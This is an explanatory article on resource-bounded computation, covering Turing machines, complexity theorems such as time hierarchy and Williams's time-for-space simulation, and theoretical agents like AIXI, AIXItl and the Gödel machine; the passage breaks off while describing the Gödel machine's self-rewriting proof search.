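# Resource-bounded computation: Turing machines and systems that must manage their own time and memory

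## Turing machines, real computers, and the difference between spending and managing

Resource-bounded computation is computation by a system that can run out of time or memory, as every physical computer can. The standard theory of computing starts instead from the Turing machine, an abstract computer with unlimited memory and no deadline. This works for most of the theory's purposes, such as establishing how many steps a program takes and how much memory it uses. But the theory doesn't cover how a system with limited time and memory should choose what to compute, what to keep and when to stop. Any system that must act while it is still working out what to do faces these choices constantly, and several groups of researchers have tried to build a theory that includes them.

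### A machine that adds one

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the machine in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He wanted to know which real numbers a machine could write out digit by digit, so he needed an exact account of what a machine may do. He modeled the machine on a person calculating on paper. He gave it a finite number of internal conditions, defending his definitions on the ground that human memory is necessarily limited, but he set no limit on the amount of paper.

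The paper became a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol from a finite list. A head sits over one square at a time. The internal conditions are now called states, and the machine is always in exactly one of them. A fixed table of rules determines each step using only the current state and the scanned symbol. For each such pair, it gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (one square at most), and the state to enter next.

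Turing's first example of a machine has four states. It prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square, and starts over. Turing meant it to run forever, because he wanted to compute numbers whose digits never end. Later textbooks usually describe machines that are meant to stop and give an answer. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives the machine a halting state. Once the machine enters it, nothing on the tapes can change, and the output tape holds the result.

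A very small halting machine adds one to a binary number. It has a single state, "carry", apart from the halting state, and its head starts on the rightmost digit.

| Symbol under the head | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | one square left | carry |
| 0 | 1 | stay | halt |
| blank | 1 | stay | halt |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary. The head reads the last 1, writes 0 and moves left. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left again. Then it reads 0, writes 1 and halts. After three steps, the tape holds 1100, which is twelve.

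With 111, or seven, the machine changes all three digits to 0, moves to the blank square to their left, writes 1 there and halts, leaving 1000. The input had not occupied that fourth square. On a strip of exactly three squares, the machine could not have written the 1, and the result would have been 000, as when an old car's odometer rolls over. The rule table has no entry for a missing square because Turing's tape never runs out of squares.

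### The computer on the desk

A laptop, by contrast, has finite memory. If it has 16 GiB, that is 2^34 bytes, or 2^37 bits, which is about 137 billion. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the memory can be in at most 2^(2^37) states, a number with about 41 billion digits. Counting the disk and the processor's registers makes the exponent larger, but the number of states is still finite. The laptop is therefore what computer scientists call a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and no further storage.

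An odd consequence of this verdict is that one could find out whether a finite device with no outside input ever halts by waiting long enough. A commenter worked this out in the discussion under Noosphere89's (2025) LessWrong post, *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* A device with n bits of storage has 2^n possible states, and each state determines the next. If the device returns to an earlier state, it loops forever, and it runs out of new states within 2^n steps. It therefore either halts within that time or never halts. No program can settle this question for every Turing machine, as Katz (2011) proves in *Notes on Complexity Theory*.

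Describing the laptop as a finite automaton is correct but almost entirely useless, since no one will run it for 2^(2^37) steps. O'Reilly's *Computer Science* notes that the Turing machine is technically strictly more powerful than a real computer, but that the automaton for a machine with just 1 GB of memory would need more than 2^1,000,000,000 states.

Size is part of the reason, but Noosphere89 relies on a better one, that the same code keeps working when someone adds memory. A program that checks whether a word is a palindrome does not have to change when its owner buys a larger machine, whereas a finite automaton for the same job has a maximum word length built into its states, so longer words need a new automaton. On this view, a real computer deserves to be called "Turing-equivalent" because the limit lies in its current hardware, not in the program.

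Another commenter, jbash, rejected this, arguing that any device anyone can build has a finite amount of tape, so a program that keeps adding items to a list will eventually crash with an out-of-memory error. Time and energy are limited too, and the machine can withstand only a limited amount of wear.

The two sides mostly disagree about a word. *Universality*, a set of Princeton University course notes, states that programming languages match the Turing machine in power only if their memory is extensible. Someone who studies programs can reasonably assume that it is, but the assumption doesn't help a device that has to run for the next hour with the memory it already has. For such a device, the important moment is the one jbash mentions, when the memory is full, and the program text that Noosphere89 defends may well not specify what to do then.

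### Time and memory as functions of the input

None of this means that the theory of computing ignores resources. It measures them with some care, and the measurements take a particular form.

The adding machine took three steps on 1011 and four on 111. Running time depends on the input, so theorists express it as a function of the input's length. Arora and Barak say that a machine computes a function in time T(n) if, on every input of length n, it halts with the right answer after at most T(n) steps. For the adding machine, T(n) = n + 1, which it reaches when all n digits are 1. Katz similarly measures memory as the largest number of squares a machine writes on, excluding the input and output tapes, over all inputs of a given length. The adding machine, which has only one tape, writes on at most n + 1 squares. A machine cannot fill squares faster than it takes steps, so it never uses more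 space than time, as Rao (2018) notes in *Turing Machines and Boolean Circuits*.

These are worst-case figures, which can be far from typical. The adding machine's running time counts as n + 1, but on a random string of digits it soon meets a 0 and stops, after about two steps on average, however long the number is.

Theorists also ignore constant factors. They write T(n) = O(n), read "order n", if there is a constant c such that T(n) is at most c times n for every sufficiently large n. For example, n + 1 and 100n are both of order n. Such a statement is asymptotic, meaning that it holds for large inputs but doesn't give a bound for any particular input.

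The rate of growth survives, and it matters a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts Euclid's algorithm with exponential search. Euclid's algorithm finds whether two numbers have a common factor in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller one, which is roughly its number of digits. For some other problems, every known method searches through a set of cases that grows at least exponentially with the length of the input. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a search of 2^n steps takes about a second for an input of length 30 and more than 36 years for an input of length 60.

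Running time also depends somewhat on the details of the machine. Arora and Barak describe a three-tape machine that recognises palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. It copies the input to a second tape, returns to the start of the input, and then reads one copy forwards and the other backwards, comparing them. This takes about 3n steps for an input of length n. With a single tape, the head has to move back and forth between the two ends, and Katz states that any such machine needs time at least of order n².

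An analyst outside the machine derives all of these functions by examining the rule table, reasoning about the worst input, and proving a bound. The adding machine has no step counter, and if it had one, none of its rules would depend on it.

### Spending and managing

A program spends resources when its use of them simply follows from the program and its input. Someone can measure that use or prove a bound on it, but doing so doesn't change how the program runs. A system manages its resources when it tracks how much time and memory it has left, compares the competing uses for them, and uses that comparison to change what it computes, what it keeps in memory and which computations it stops.

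In *Intelligence under restriction*, part of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang gives an everyday example of the difference between using a limited resource and managing it. When you write a file to a full disk, he observes, "it is you, not the computer" who decides how to make room. The computer detects that the disk is full and may display the exact number of bytes missing, but the user has to manage the space by choosing which files to keep and which to delete.

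To take over the job, the computer would need to estimate what each file is worth. A map that it can download again is a smaller loss than a photograph that exists nowhere else. It would also have to decide how long to spend comparing files while the new one waits. Ordinary computers do make small decisions like these, such as when the operating system discards cached data to free memory, so the line between the two kinds of system is not perfectly sharp. But a programmer has usually decided in advance which data may be discarded and by what rule.

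A program can run out of time just as it can run out of disk space. In *Intelligence under restriction*, Wang imagines an algorithm that needs 3 seconds to solve a problem. A user who can wait only 2 seconds usually gets no result, and waiting 4 seconds longer than necessary doesn't improve the result. The problem instance determines the running time, regardless of how long the user can wait.

A machine can enforce a time limit without managing its time. Katz defines a function whose input consists of a program, some data for it, and a row of t marks. The value is 1 if the program halts with output 1 within t steps, and 0 otherwise. A machine that computes this function has to count down the marks, so in a sense it keeps track of the steps remaining, and it stops when none are left. But no other task needs those steps, and the machine never evaluates whether some of them would be better used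 elsewhere.

Anytime algorithms come closer to managing their own time. A user can interrupt them at any moment and still get an answer, usually a better one the longer they have run. This solves the problem of the user with 2 seconds. As Wang points out, however, the environment decides when to stop, not the algorithm. A managing system would have to make that decision itself, or at least contain the part that makes it.

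Most finite machines do not have to manage their time and memory, because they have enough of both for the tasks people give them. Wang complains that theorists often take "finite" to mean "as large as needed", and he describes most existing AI systems as bounded but sufficiently equipped for the goals they attempt. They do not try tasks beyond that range. The adding machine on a strip of a thousand squares is finite, but it has no decision to make as long as nobody gives it a number of more than 999 digits. A machine has to manage its resources when the demands on them can exceed the supply and nobody outside will deal with the excess in time.

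### Agents and what they aim at

Most of the work on managing time and memory concerns agents. An agent is anything that observes and acts on its surroundings, which are called its environment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made so far.

To compare policies one needs a measure of success. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

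EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is its utility.

Suppose an agent in charge of the full disk can delete either a stored map or a folder of photographs. If it deletes the map, someone will certainly have to download it again, at a utility of −2. If it deletes the photographs, there is a 5% chance that the owner will ever want them, at a utility of −100, so the expected utility is −5. The agent should delete the map.

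That calculation was short, but with a million files to compare, the agent might still be computing when the transfer that needed the space fails. The expected-utility formula doesn't account for the time it takes to evaluate, unless the outcomes already include the delay. That time matters for a bounded agent, which the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines as one with realistic amounts of computing power and memory, for which time in the outside world keeps passing while it deliberates. Its environment is also larger than the agent, and too large to simulate in full.

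Theorists have proposed five ways to bring these limits into a theory of agents. Some define an ideal, unlimited agent first and then limit it. Others treat the use of computation as a drawback to weigh like any other, and others look for the best program that a given machine can run. Wang treats scarcity of resources as part of what intelligence is. The fifth approach treats the agent's computing as part of the world it acts on. Theorists disagree about whether managing resources is still computation in Turing's sense, where the resources for managing come from, whether limited agents approach the unlimited ideal as their resources grow, and whether an agent should manage itself or leave that to something outside it.

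## Why the theory of computing leaves limits out of its basic model

All five proposals depart from a theory that deliberately leaves time and memory unlimited. Turing had a good reason for this choice in 1936, and much of the later theory still depends on it.

### A proof about every possible procedure

In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true or false. This is the Entscheidungsproblem, or decision problem, in the title of Turing's paper, and Turing showed that no such procedure exists. To prove this, he had to rule out every possible procedure, including those that would use more paper than the world contains. If he had limited his machines to a million squares of tape, he would have proved only that no procedure works within a million squares, and one that needed more might still have existed.

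Limiting the length of proofs can also change the answer to Hilbert's question from no to yes, without providing a practical procedure. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* describes a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel raised this point with the mathematician John von Neumann. A computer can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. With two possible symbols and n = 1000, there are at least 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson remarks that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the computer finished checking them.

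The usual proof that no machine can decide halting depends on the model having no limit on time or memory. Suppose a machine H could tell, for any machine and any input, whether that machine eventually halts. Someone could then use H to build a machine D that takes the description of a machine, loops forever if that machine halts on its own description, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it doesn't halt, so H cannot exist.

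But D contains all of H and a little more. If every machine had to stay within the same fixed limit, D might go slightly over it, and there would be no contradiction.

### One program for every length of input

The unlimited tape is useful to programmers because, as Noosphere89 points out, the same code keeps working when someone adds memory. The adding machine needs only three rules, whereas a table of its answers for just the 64-digit inputs would need 2^64 entries, about 18 billion billion. The unlimited tape also simplifies proofs about programs, since one proof that a sorting program is correct covers lists of every length, with no separate clause for each size of memory.

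Real machine code can directly address only a fixed amount of memory. The 6502, a processor in many home computers of the late 1970s, identifies each byte by a 16-digit binary address, so a program can refer directly to only 65,536 bytes. Extra memory doesn't help such a program unless someone rewrites it or adds hardware to switch between banks of memory. A Turing machine has no such limit because it never refers to a square by number and only moves to adjacent squares. The idealisation therefore describes a program as its author thinks of it better than it describes the code the processor runs, and the author's view is usually the right one to model when designing and checking programs.

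### More time solves more problems

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns reintroduced limits in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965). They kept the unlimited tape but measured how a machine's running time grows with its input.

Their best-known result is the time hierarchy theorem. In its standard form, which F. C. Hennie and Stearns reached a year later, it applies to any two time bounds f(n) and g(n) where g grows faster than f(n) · log f(n). Some problem then has a solution in time g(n) but none in time f(n) on any multitape Turing machine. (The theorem also requires that a machine can work out the limit g(n) within about g(n) steps, which holds for all the usual functions.)

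The proof reuses the machine D but gives it a time limit. Let f(n) = n² and g(n) = n³. The input is now the description of a machine M, plus padding to make it longer. D runs M on this same input for at most n³ of D's own steps. If M finishes in that time with a yes or a no, D gives the opposite answer. Suppose M could solve D's problem in n² steps. D can imitate those steps in about n² log n steps, times a constant that depends on M. With enough padding this is less than n³, so D finishes the imitation and contradicts M, which means M does not solve D's problem. D caused trouble under a shared limit because it needed slightly more than the machine it contradicted. Here D has a larger limit, and the proof shows how much larger it has to be.

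The hierarchy theorem covers artificial problems, and theorists have found it hard to extend to problems that people want to solve. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, extended it to a standard problem in program analysis. The problem is, roughly, to determine whether a program whose procedures call one another can get from one point to another when every call has to return to where it came from. The known algorithms take time close to N³ for an input of size N. Majumdar showed how to encode any T-step Turing machine run as an instance of this problem of size about √T. If a multitape machine could solve the problem in time N^1.9, for example, it could find the result of a T-step run in about (√T)^1.9 = T^0.95 steps, which would contradict the hierarchy theorem. Researchers had studied the problem since the 1960s without proving that it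 takes more than linear time.

Such a proof rests on no unproved assumption, so Majumdar's bound does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which many other lower bounds assume. Under that hypothesis, the standard puzzle 3-SAT, finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of small conditions, takes time exponential in n. OpenAI and Anthropic have published proofs, produced by their AI systems, that the hypothesis is false. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, independent researchers had yet to verify them, although Majumdar already treats the hypothesis as refuted, as do Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. The new algorithms would take 2^O(n/√log n) steps. With constants ignored, that is still about 2^224,000 for a million variables, down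 from 2^1,000,000.

### Constant factors and changes of machine

Hartmanis and Stearns also proved the linear speed-up theorem. For any multitape machine that runs in time T(n), another machine solves the same problem in about T(n)/10 steps, plus roughly n steps to read the input. The factor of ten can be replaced by any other constant.

The new machine treats each block of 60 old squares as one square holding a single, much more complicated symbol. In 60 steps the old head could not get past a neighbouring block. So the new machine visits the two neighbours and returns, which takes four moves, and has then read everything that could affect the next 60 old steps. Its rule table gives the result directly, and writing it down takes at most two more moves, so the new machine does the work of 60 old steps in at most six.

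With three symbols, as in the adding machine, a block of 60 squares has 3^60 possible contents, or about 4 × 10^28. The new machine needs a symbol for each of them, and its rule table has to cover the combinations, so nobody could build it. But Turing's definition only requires the table to be finite, and a step counts as one step however large the table is. A constant factor in the running time therefore depends heavily on the choice of alphabet, which is a good reason for theorists to drop it. The same packing reduces the number of squares by any constant factor. In Wang's example, though, the user could wait only 2 seconds and the algorithm took 3, so a constant factor determined whether the user could use it.

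Changing the number of tapes matters more, but the slowdown is at most quadratic. To imitate a machine with several tapes, a one-tape machine can store their contents side by side and mark where each head stands. For every original step, it sweeps across the part of the tape in use, which after t steps is at most about t squares long. So t steps become on the order of t² steps, a slowdown that Strassle and Subercaseaux trace to the 1965 paper.

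An ordinary computer can go straight to any address in its memory, and theorists model it as a random-access machine. A multitape Turing machine can imitate t steps of such a machine in order t² steps. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles*, give evidence that it cannot do much better. They let both kinds of machine consult a black box that holds random answers to short questions, and found a function that the random-access machine then computes in order n steps, while every multitape machine needs close to n². The result does not prove that the same gap exists without the box.

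Squaring a polynomial gives another polynomial, so none of these changes turns a polynomial-time problem into an exponential one. This is the main reason theorists can use something as clumsy as a Turing machine to classify problems. Aaronson sees ignoring such details of the machine as a great advantage of the polynomial/exponential distinction. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they solve some problems in polynomial time for which nobody knows a polynomial method on an ordinary computer. Aaronson concedes the objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000. He replies that "polynomial" has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it.

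A polynomial increase in the number of steps can still make a single run impractical. At a billion steps a second, a computation of a billion steps takes one second, but squaring the number of steps raises that to nearly 32 years.

### A problem with no fastest program

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. The complexity of such a problem therefore can't be defined as the running time of the fastest program that solves it.

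Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some yes-or-no questions about whole numbers have no fastest program. For one such question, if a program finds the answer for the number n in T(n) steps, another program finds it in at most log T(n) steps, for all but finitely many n. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also holds for speed-ups even greater than this logarithmic one. It applies to memory as well as time, and to any other measure of resource use that meets two mild conditions.

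One can build such a question by putting all programs in a numbered list and giving program i a limit of h(n − i) steps on the number n, where h is a function that grows extremely fast. To answer for n, one searches the programs up to number n for the first that is still on the list and answers within its limit, then gives the opposite answer and crosses that program off. A program that answers the question correctly is never crossed off, so a correct program i must exceed h(n − i) steps on all but finitely many numbers.

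Another program can store a list of which of the first thousand programs the rule will ever cross off. For large n, it never has to run those thousand again. The others have much smaller limits, because h(n − 1000) is tiny next to h(n), so the program with the list finishes much sooner. A list covering the first million programs would make it faster still. Each list is finite, but there is no general method for determining its contents, so a programmer may know that a faster program exists and have no way to write it.

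Each program in Blum's sequence is faster than the one before on all but finitely many inputs. On any particular number, the improvement must stop. A program that takes 2^65,536 steps could be replaced by one that takes 65,536, then 16, then 4, but soon there are no steps left to save. The exceptions must therefore spread to larger and larger numbers as the programs get faster, so the sequence can continue forever only if there are infinitely many inputs. A computer with fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs, and if any of them answer correctly for all inputs up to a certain size, at least one of those has the shortest worst-case time.

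### Williams's trade of time for memory

A machine never uses more memory than time, and it can get by with less. In 1977, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant published a proof that any multitape computation of t steps can be reproduced using order t / log t squares. Nobody improved much on that for multitape machines for almost fifty years. Then Ryan Williams, in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), reduced this to order √(t log t). According to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), he found the idea so improbable that he assumed his rough proof contained a mistake and set it aside for two months.

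Take t = 10^12. The base-2 logarithm of t is about 40. With constants ignored, the memory figures are as follows.

| Method | Squares for t = 10^12 |
|---|---|
| Running the machine directly | up to 10^12 |
| Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, t / log t | about 25 billion |
| Williams, √(t log t) | about 6.3 million |

The saving is possible because a machine can reuse memory but not time, as CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* points out. Williams divides the run into periods of b steps and each tape into blocks of b squares. With a small adjustment to the machine, each head stays within one block during a period. Working out what happened in a period then requires only the result of the previous period and, for each tape, the contents of the current block when the head last left it. These depend on earlier periods in the same way, so the whole run becomes a tree with the last period at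 the root and the starting tape at the leaves.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps one block of b squares for each of its t/b levels, which takes t squares in total and saves no memory. Williams uses an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It adds a new value into memory that is already in use and later subtracts it, so all the levels can share the same b squares. The total number of squares is then of order b + (t/b) · log b, and the best choice of b is about √(t log t). In the example, this gives about 160,000 periods of 6.3 million steps each.

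This approach discards almost every intermediate result and recomputes it whenever it is needed. Williams doesn't know in advance which blocks the heads will visit, so his simulation tries every possible pattern of movements until one is consistent. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives its running time as 2^O(√(t log t)). With the hidden constant set to 1, simulating a run of a trillion steps would take 2 to the power of 6.3 million steps, a number with about 1.9 million digits. The original run takes 17 minutes at a billion steps a second.

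Henzinger and colleagues reduce the time somewhat by letting the machine also borrow memory that is already full, provided it restores the contents at the end. It is as if the computer with the full disk could temporarily use the owner's photographs as scratch paper. This cuts the free memory to order √t and the time to 2^O(√t), but the borrowed memory is enormous. For t = 10^12, the number of steps would still have about 300,000 digits, again ignoring constants.

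Williams uses his theorem for a theoretical purpose, to separate time from memory. He shows that for any exponent k below 2, some problems can be solved in memory s but not in time s^k. If every problem solvable in memory s could be solved that fast, his simulation would solve them all in less memory than s, which an older hierarchy theorem for memory rules out. Previously known gaps between time and memory on general machines were much smaller.

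In 2025, Williams could not extend the simulation to random-access machines, which are closer to real computers. In the abstract of *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (2026), he announces joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines. Henzinger and colleagues describe an OpenAI manuscript that would let a random-access computation of t steps run in about t^0.8 memory.

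### Von Neumann's complaint and Aaronson's case

Von Neumann objected to this kind of reasoning in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He complained that formal logic considers only whether a chain of reasoning reaches its result in finitely many steps, and ignores how long the chain is. He argued that the length matters for a real automaton because people build automata to deliver results within a certain time. Each component also has a small chance of failing at each operation, so a long enough chain will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. If one step in 10^12 fails at random, a run of 10^12 steps has only about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and Williams's simulation of that run would have no realistic chance of doing so.

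Complexity theory answered part of this complaint by counting steps. Aaronson argues that the count matters to philosophers as well as engineers. He grants that it is of little philosophical interest whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20, but says complexity theorists usually deal with gaps so large that they amount to differences in kind, like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

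The rest of Gödel's letter supports the same point. Gödel asked whether a machine could find proofs of n symbols in a number of steps proportional to n, or even n², without searching through all the strings. If it could, he wrote, machines could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms, even though Turing had shown that Hilbert's general procedure is impossible. With any polynomial allowed in place of n or n², this is the P versus NP problem, which remains open. The problem cannot be stated in terms of computability alone, because everything in it is computable.

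Aaronson opens his essay with Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians commonly make the mistake of assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing thought this assumption useful but false. It is particularly bad to make about a bounded agent, which may know the rules of chess perfectly but have only 30 seconds to find a move.

The theorems do not help the agent decide how to use those 30 seconds, because in all of them someone outside the machine sets the limit and counts the steps. The clock in D stops the machine after n³ steps because the theorist chose that limit. Theorists also use bounds proved from outside to judge online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. Some guarantees for agents hold only in the limit of long running times. Williams's simulation saves memory by discarding results and recomputing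 them, but Williams made that tradeoff himself when he chose the block length. The simulation isn't given the length of the original run, so it tries one guess after another until one works, and it has no rule for deciding that the answer is no longer worth the wait.

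## The view that the ideal agent should be defined first and limited afterwards

Some theorists first define how an agent should act if it had unlimited time and memory. They then look for programs that come close to this behavior with limited time and memory.

This order of work goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In a 1969 paper with Patrick Hayes, he divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in such a way that the solutions to problems follow from the representation, and the heuristic part finds those solutions. McCarthy gave priority to "epistemological adequacy", which a representation has if it can express the facts that someone actually knows about the world. A program that cannot represent the fact that shops close at night will plan an evening shopping trip badly, however fast it searches.

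The computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied the same order to the whole agent in a theory he first presented in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. A program could play perfect chess by searching the whole game, but driving a car would still not be trivial, because even stating the problem exactly is hard. He offers an agent called AIXI as the missing definition.

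### AIXI

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. Hutter assumes nothing about the environment except that a computer program could generate its responses, possibly with some randomness. AIXI then chooses each action in four steps:

1. List every program that could be the environment, meaning every program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.
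2. Cross out the programs that disagree with what the agent has observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
4. For every policy, work out the total future reward it would earn under each remaining program, and add these totals up using the weights. Take the next action of the policy with the highest sum.

As a formula, the best policy is

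p* = arg max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where q runs over the remaining programs, V(p, q) is the reward that policy p would collect from q between now and cycle m, and "arg max" means the p that makes the sum largest. This is the expected-utility formula with weights in place of known probabilities. The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

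Suppose that only two programs remain, and that the agent can pull one of two levers in each cycle. The left lever always gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever gives 0 under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and 3 under the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are in effect 80% and 20%. With one cycle left, the right lever has an expected reward of 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left one.

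With ten cycles left, pulling the left lever every time earns 10. But trying the right lever once reveals which program is correct, and the agent can then stick to the better lever. This strategy earns 9 under the first program and 30 under the second, or 13.2 on average, so AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate rule for when to explore.

AIXI uses experience very efficiently, but its definition does not account for computing time. Hutter gives the example of AIXI receiving an encrypted message along with the public key used to encrypt it. AIXI has almost nothing left to learn, because a short program can recover the message by searching for the key's two prime factors. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the definition counts only cycles of interaction. Hutter calls this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights that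 made an elegant theory possible.

No program can carry out the four steps exactly, partly because the list of programs is infinite. A more serious problem is that some of them run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can identify which ones. A short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might still reproduce the agent's whole history, and its large weight could then change which action is best. Hutter notes that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but one can never be sure that it has settled. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finding AIXI's action may be even harder than the halting problem, unless an action close to the best is acceptable.

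### Levin search

Since AIXI has no limits, anyone who wants a working system has to add them. Several designs do this, and they differ in whether the system chooses how to use its time or the designer fixes that in advance.

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. It runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs, here by multiplying, until one prints 83 and 97. A program of length ℓ gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the running time. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if some program of length ℓ would find and check the answer in T steps, universal search needs at most about 2^ℓ · T steps.

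For a 20-bit program, that factor is about a million. If the program takes a millisecond, Levin search takes at most about 17 minutes. For a 100-bit program that also takes a millisecond, the factor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and the limit rises to about 40 billion billion years. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, so most useful programs are much longer.

The factor doesn't depend on the size of the input, though, so a theory that ignores constant factors counts Levin search as being as fast as the best program. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes fun of this by noting that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, which is no comfort to the runner.

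Levin search sets each program's share of the running time by the program's length alone and does not adjust it during the search. A program that has printed only wrong answers therefore keeps its share, and one that is about to finish gets no extra time.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's 2002 paper also presents his own search algorithm, which reduces Levin's multiplicative factor to 5. It doesn't need answers that are easy to check, but it does need a formal specification of the problem. Three processes run side by side:

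- One uses 10% of the time to go through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within some time bound.
- Another uses 10% to calculate what those bounds come to for the input at hand.
- The last uses 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far, first for 1 step, then from the beginning again for 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on, until it finishes.

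The factor of 5 comes from the restarts and the 80% share. If the best program is certain to finish within t steps, the first run that is long enough has at most 2t steps, and all the runs together take less than 4t. Since the runs get 80% of the total time, the total is less than 5t.

Hutter illustrates the result with matrix multiplication. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations for two n × n matrices, and nobody knows whether a method exists that needs only on the order of n² log n. If one does, and it has a proof of correctness and an easily computed time bound, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large matrices within a factor of 5 of that speed. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, because Hutter's algorithm searches only programs that come with a proof.

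However, the proof search adds a fixed number of steps. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, this number is about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², with a hidden constant set to 1. A proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, is very short for a proof about a program, but it would add roughly 10^309 steps. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous", and Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2^500 "do not even make sense within this universe". Schmidhuber also reports that Hutter later reduced the factor of 5 almost to 1, but this does not reduce the fixed number of steps.

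Hutter's algorithm makes one choice about time when it switches to the program with the lowest proven bound. But Hutter set the 10/10/80 split, and the algorithm keeps to it whether or not the proof search is finding better programs.

### AIXItl

AIXItl, which Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is a computable version of AIXI. Its designer limits each program to l bits and t steps per cycle, and also sets a maximum length for proofs.

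In each cycle, every candidate program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, so a program that overestimated its reward could control what the agent does. To prevent this, AIXItl searches for proofs before its first action and only admits a program if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own expected reward, as defined by AIXI's weights. In each cycle, it then runs every admitted program for up to t steps and assigns an estimate of 0 to any that don't finish.

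There are on the order of 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1 billion, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 4 × 10^22 years for each action. The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

In return, AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits t and l that has a short enough proof. Hutter points out some gaps in this guarantee. A program might act very well but be unable to justify a high estimate, and AIXItl would then ignore it. A program may also have to carry on a plan that another program began, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

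AIXItl also far exceeds the time limit t in its name. Hutter says the best result would be an agent that uses at most t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent within that limit, but he warns that such an agent may not exist. His theorem compares programs that have t steps per cycle with AIXItl, which has t · 2^l.

The designer sets all three limits, and AIXItl cannot change them. A candidate program may divide its t steps cleverly, but AIXItl gives it the same t steps for a trivial decision as for one that affects the rest of its life. AIXItl also cannot shorten the initial search for proofs. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the agent earns a reward each time it presses a lever. AIXItl would earn nothing until it had finished examining proofs.

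### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, uses the lever to explain the advantage of his own design, an agent that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that decides how to use its time. Such an agent could start out as AIXItl, find a short proof that pressing the lever is better than continuing the search, and start pressing.

A Gödel machine initially consists of two subprograms that share a computer. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. Time spent computing therefore lowers the machine's utility whenever it could have earned a reward in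 that time.

The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(keep the current code)

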